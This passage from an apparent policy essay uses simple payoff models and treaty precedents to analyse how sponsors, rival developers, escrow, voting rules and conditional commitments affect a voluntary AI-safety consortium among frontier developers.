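A more expensive measure would need a higher chance of detection. Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, finds the same general result for climate agreements, where better monitoring lets countries promise deeper cuts without being tempted to cheat. But if developers expect the race to end soon and value next year at only half of this year, the later gains are worth 5 and they gain by cheating even if detection is certain.

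A sponsor that wants to pay for monitoring has plenty to fund. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from a Beijing-based organisation whose contributors include Alibaba, Huawei and several Western universities, assessed how prepared 24 countries are for the risks of frontier AI. Most had the necessary institutions but were weaker at evaluating models and verifying compliance. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. American funding for the nuclear test ban's monitoring stations is a good precedent, because the stations can detect a test whether or not the United States ratifies the treaty.

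The effect of a sponsor's name is harder to judge. A foundation that sells no AI can make a fund look less like an industry project. But Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, worry that investors and customers will take broad support for AI safety as a sign that somebody has dealt with the problem. They compare universal support to the Catholic Church after 1983, when it removed its "devil's advocate's" power to argue against proposed saints and then canonised people faster than ever. The comparison is a bit playful, but it fairly illustrates that a list of supporters is weak evidence if none of them had a reason to object.

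### A rival that pays instead of joining

Now add a sixth developer, which stays outside the pact. It gets 15 from the five members' measures and spends nothing on its own. It can also release its models sooner, and this advantage costs each member 6 in lost business. Each member then gets

15 − 10 − 6 = −1,

so the pact fails.

In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, the economist Scott Barrett describes a similar problem in environmental treaties that he calls "trade leakage". When some countries cut their output of a harmful chemical, production moves to countries outside the treaty. If AI customers moved to the developer without the safety measure, the members would lose money and more people would use the less careful company's models. Developers already plan for this. For example, OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework allowed it to adjust its safeguards if a competitor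 released a high-risk system without comparable ones.

The rival can save the pact by paying each member more than 1. It can afford to pay 2 to each, or 10 in total, because it gains at least 15 from the pact, and more if the customers the members lose switch to it.

| | Each of the five members gets | The rival gets |
|---|---|---|
| No pact | 0 | 0 |
| Pact, with no payment from the rival | −1 | 15 or more |
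| Pact, with the rival paying 2 to each member | 1 | 5 or more |
| All six adopt the measure | 8 | 8 |

The rival's money does some good, because without it no developer would adopt the measure. But the measure still doesn't cover the rival's own models, and the members would be much better off if the rival joined and gave up its head start. Whether the rival would also be better off depends on how much business it takes from the members. If it takes none, it gets 5 by paying and 8 by joining. If it takes all 30 that the members lose, it gets 35 by paying and has no reason to join.

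The members could try to charge more, but the rival may not believe their threat to refuse a payment of 1.1, because even that amount leaves the members slightly better off than having no pact.

The money also gives the rival influence that an ordinary outsider would not have. If it stops paying, each member's payoff falls from 1 to −1, which gives the member a reason to leave. The rival could use this to press the members to drop a test that its own models might one day have to pass. Something like this happened at the test ban commission, where the United States withheld money for inspections because it doubted they would work.

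A pact that depends on the rival's money to survive is also more vulnerable to cheating. A member that cheats still gains 7 in the first year, but it now risks losing only 1 a year after that, a total of 9 in today's value. Deterring it requires at least a 78% chance of detection, compared with 16% without a rival. A sponsor that rescues such a pact should also pay for better monitoring.

Barrett is sceptical of what payments alone can achieve. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, rich countries pay poorer ones to phase out harmful chemicals. He argues that this mainly replaced the problem of getting rich countries to cut their own emissions with the problem of getting them to pay for cuts elsewhere. The five developers would have a similar difficulty, because they would still have to trust each other to run the tests and would also have to trust the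 rival to keep paying.

American antitrust law would be another obstacle. A company that pays its competitors to adopt something that delays their products could appear to be paying them not to compete. In *FTC v. Actavis* (2013), the Supreme Court allowed an antitrust challenge to a drug company's payments to rivals that had agreed to delay cheaper versions of its product. A gift to an independent fund that pays for testing at any developer would carry much less legal risk.

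### When one uncovered developer is enough

The effect of the rival's absence depends on how the risks from different developers combine. Suppose a developer has a 10% chance of causing a serious accident in a given year without the measure and a 1% chance with it. Suppose also that a deliberate attacker has a 10% chance of succeeding with an unprotected model and a 1% chance with a protected one.

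| Type of risk | No developer covered | Five of six covered | All six covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate accidents, expected number a year | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Chance of at least one accident | 47% | 14% | 6% |
| Chance that an attacker succeeds using the least protected model | 10% | 10% | 1% |

Many harms add up from separate incidents, such as an AI agent breaking into a company's systems or giving dangerous medical advice. Each incident does limited damage, and preventing any one of them is worthwhile. Covering five of the six developers achieves 83% of the reduction that covering all six would. If the rival will pay for that coverage but will not join, the members should probably take the money.

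The result is less comforting if a single accident would be an irreversible catastrophe. Covering five developers still lowers the chance of a disaster from 47% to 14%, but most of the remaining risk comes from the rival. The more dangerous the rival is, the less it helps to cover the others. If the rival had a 90% chance of causing a disaster instead of 10%, covering the other five would lower the overall chance only from about 94% to about 90%.

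An attacker who wants help with a biological weapon makes the problem worse, because they will look for the model with the weakest safeguards. Precautions at five companies won't stop them if a sixth sells an equally capable model without those precautions. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer called this kind of problem a "weakest link". He imagined a low-lying island where each resident maintains a stretch of the dike, and the lowest stretch determines whether the island floods. Models differ in ability, though, so if the sixth company's model were a year behind the others, their safeguards would still delay the attacker by a year.

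The payments in the example would also stop working. If the measure protects anyone only when all six developers adopt it, the five members get

0 − 10 − 6 = −16,

and the rival would have to pay them more than 80 in total for a pact that made nobody safer. If it joined instead, it would receive the full benefit of 18 at a cost of 10. A rival that took the danger seriously and trusted the others to keep their word would therefore want to join, so its offer to pay instead suggests that it doubts one or the other.

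A foundation that has no models leaves no gap in any of these cases. If a chip supplier's own models are well behind the frontier, they do not leave a gap either, but the supplier can widen the gap by selling chips to the one developer that refuses to test.

### Deep promises or many members

A consortium can weaken its rules until an unbound sponsor agrees to join. Economists and political scientists have debated for decades whether that is a good trade. According to VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions*, Barrett predicted in 1994 that environmental agreements would have either many signatories who promised very little or a few who promised a lot.

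Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, define a treaty's depth as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They were responding to scholars who had concluded that punishment is rarely necessary because states keep most of their treaties. Downs and colleagues compare those scholars to a school official who sees that an orchestra makes few mistakes after losing most of its rehearsals, but doesn't notice that it has switched to easier music.

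They illustrate the point with two countries that each charge a 100% tariff. The larger the cut they agree on, the more each would gain by cheating, and the longer the retaliation the other must threaten. To support a 5% cut, each must threaten two periods of retaliation. Even a threat to retaliate forever cannot support a cut of more than about 37%.

This is a good reason to be cautious about the Seoul commitments of 2024, which led most of the companies to publish safety frameworks but allowed those frameworks to be thin.

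Downs and colleagues suggest that a group could make deeper commitments by admitting only states that will seldom need to break the rules, though they do not know whether states have to choose between deep commitments and broad membership. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, argues that they often don't have to. If eleven countries vote on a single pollution limit, the country in the middle decides. If the six least willing are left out, the middle one of the remaining five will want a stricter limit. But this happens only because every country has to accept the same limit. If each can have its own, as under the Montreal Protocol, a reluctant country can join without weakening the limits the others accept.

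Bernauer and colleagues' study of treaties partly supports both sides. Treaties with specific obligations had fewer members, as Downs and colleagues would expect. But monitoring and enforcement provisions did not significantly deter countries from joining, and treaties with procedures for settling disputes had more members. The study covers treaties that governments concluded, so it may miss cases in which a demand for inspections ended the talks. It still suggests that a consortium could propose outside checks without deterring everyone from joining.

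Modest promises can sometimes achieve more in total. In one of Harstad's models, the largest coalition that holds together has

1 + 2 ÷ w members,

where w is the weight each member gives to the others' interests when it decides how much to contribute. If w is 1, the promises are as deep as possible but only three parties join. If w is 0.4, six join. Each member's contribution depends on w multiplied by the number of other members, which is 2 in both cases, so six modest members contribute twice as much in total as three ambitious ones.

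If w falls below 0.4, a climate treaty can keep adding members, because there are nearly 200 countries. Frontier AI has perhaps half a dozen leading developers in the West and a few in China. Once they have all joined, weaker promises attract no new members and only make the pact worse. Harstad likewise finds that the broad, shallow approach works best when there are many potential members and few that would join whatever the terms.

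Timing may also matter. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that large groups struggle to agree on deep commitments in their first trade agreement but not in later ones. An AI consortium could therefore start with a few developers and strict rules, and admit others later on the same terms.

None of this research deals much with weakest links, because its main examples are trade and pollution, where one party's reductions usually help even if another makes none. Gilligan's solution of letting each party have its own limit would not stop an attacker from choosing the model with the weakest safeguards. To address that danger, a consortium needs the same strict rule for every capable developer, which is easier to achieve if it asks for very little else. A pact covering only biological weapons and the theft of model weights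 might attract a rival that would never accept a long list of duties.

### Money that a sponsor cannot withdraw overnight

If a sponsor will not join, the consortium can at least make the sponsor's money harder to withdraw. In the example, the rival could put 30 into escrow, an account held by a neutral party, to cover three years of payments. Each member would receive its yearly payment of 2 once an auditor confirmed that it had adopted the measure. The rival could no longer threaten to withhold the next payment, and a member that left would lose its share.

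*Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* proposes something similar for countries, which would pay into a common fund when they joined and get refunds based on how much they cut emissions. This would give them a reason to join, comply and stay. But the countries paying into the fund are also the ones that have to cut emissions, whereas an outside sponsor's escrow makes its payments reliable without restricting its models. The escrow also runs out, so the sponsor should top it up every year, well before the last payment is due.

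Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest stricter limits for a small independent body that would judge how well companies control their AI systems. Laboratories and large investors would pay a levy into a pooled account, and nobody could provide more than 20% of the money. The body would need two years of funding before publishing its first judgement, and no laboratory or fund it judged could have a seat.

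By that standard, OpenAI's share of the Alignment Project, about 21%, is slightly too large, as is the American share of the test ban commission's budget. But a cap on each contributor would not be enough if the contributors had the same interests. Five developers that each paid 20% could all object to the same judgement and leave together. The levy on investors helps, although many of them own shares in the developers.

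### Votes and minimum duties

A consortium should not let a company vote on a duty that the company has not accepted. Intelsat's investors had votes in proportion to their money, but they were also bound by its rules. In an AI consortium, a cloud company that wanted to help decide which tests developers must pass would first have to accept those tests for its own models.

This rule should apply only to companies with a commercial interest. If nobody else had a vote, the developers would write their own rules. Academics and people who could be harmed by a model have no models to test, and are the most likely to ask for a standard that the developers find inconvenient.

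Recusal, or sitting out a decision in which one has an interest, works well for individual cases. Google's representative, for example, could leave the room while a board discussed an audit of Gemini. Recusal works badly for general rules, such as a threshold for dangerous capabilities, because they affect every developer, and if all the developers' representatives left there might be nobody to vote. Those decisions need a board with an independent majority, like the one Hassabis proposed for the standards authority.

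The arrangement can be fair even if a sponsor does not accept every duty of a member. Gilligan's argument for different limits suggests that the four kinds of sponsor in the first section should have different duties.

| Sponsor | A reasonable minimum |
|---|---|
| Foundation | Disclose any AI investments and give a year's notice before it stops paying |
| Supplier or investor | Set no payment terms that penalise a developer for delaying a dangerous model |
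| Government | Explain in advance what it will do if a member breaks its promise |
| Competing developer | Run the same tests on its own models and publish the results |

Rosenbacke and colleagues want everyone who builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier AI to explain publicly who inside the organisation can say no, who outside it checks the decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. An acceptable answer has to name a person, give a date and a number that someone else can measure, and identify a power to stop that somebody has used or tested, or admit that nobody has. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing such decisions, so they have an interest in the idea, but a sponsor could answer the questions with little effort and without slowing down.

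Suppliers could do more than the minimum. Downs and colleagues describe how governments tried for years, with little success, to limit the oil that tankers discharged at sea. From 1978 they instead required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water. Every tanker has to visit a port, so governments could enforce this rule without catching ships discharging oil at sea. Ports could turn away ships without the right certificate or detain them, which cost operators about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect.

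A frontier developer needs a data centre in much the same way. A cloud company could refuse to host a very large training run until an independent auditor had certified the developer's safeguards. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want cloud providers, insurers and investors to make outside supervision a condition of doing business. Such conditions would turn a supplier from a passive sponsor into the one party whose refusal a developer could not ignore, unless the developer owned its own computers.

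### Promises that wait for the others

The five developers solved their original problem with a conditional promise, and they could extend it to the rival by having the pact take effect only when all six had signed. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a similar condition for their strongest measure, a contract that lets an outside supervisor halt training or a release. The contract would take effect only after a set number of laboratories had signed, so that the first to sign would not have to stop alone.

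A conditional promise is useful only if the parties cannot easily take it back. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* examines countries that each promise to cut emissions further when others do. If they are free to break these promises, the promises become "cheap talk" and the countries return to doing nothing. To make such promises binding, companies would have to sign a contract and accept the antitrust risk, or persuade a legislature to impose the rule.

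The number of signatures required should depend on the risk. For harms that add up, four or five developers would be enough to make a difference, and waiting for the last one would waste time. For a weakest-link risk, the pact has to include every developer with a sufficiently capable model. That gives each of them a veto, so the members should not delay every commitment until all have joined. They could start the tests immediately and apply the limits on release once the last developer had joined.

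A consortium could also accept a rival's money for a limited time, perhaps two years, after which the rival would have to become a full member or lose the benefits of sponsorship. The Montreal Protocol applied similar pressure by restricting trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that had not joined. India had planned to expand its production, but it signed in 1992 as its export market shrank and other countries promised to help with the cost, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. Downs and colleagues doubt that the protocol required much of its early members, which had already made most of their cuts. India is better evidence that the pressure worked, because it had been planning to produce more.

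An AI consortium has to be careful about what it withholds. If it stopped warning the rival about newly discovered jailbreaks, it would endanger the rival's users and perhaps everyone else. It would do better to withhold shared computing time, a safety certificate or a place on the list of supporters.

The members might also be tempted to extend the deadline. In the example, each of them gets 1 a year while the rival pays and 0 if the pact collapses, so they would rather keep the money than enforce the rule. They could avoid this by asking the rival for a deposit at the start. A neutral trustee would hold it and give it to the members if the rival did not join in time. The deposit would have to exceed the rival's gain from staying out, which could be as much as 27 a year if the rival takes all the business the members lose. A rival that planned to join would get its deposit back, so it would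 have little reason to refuse.
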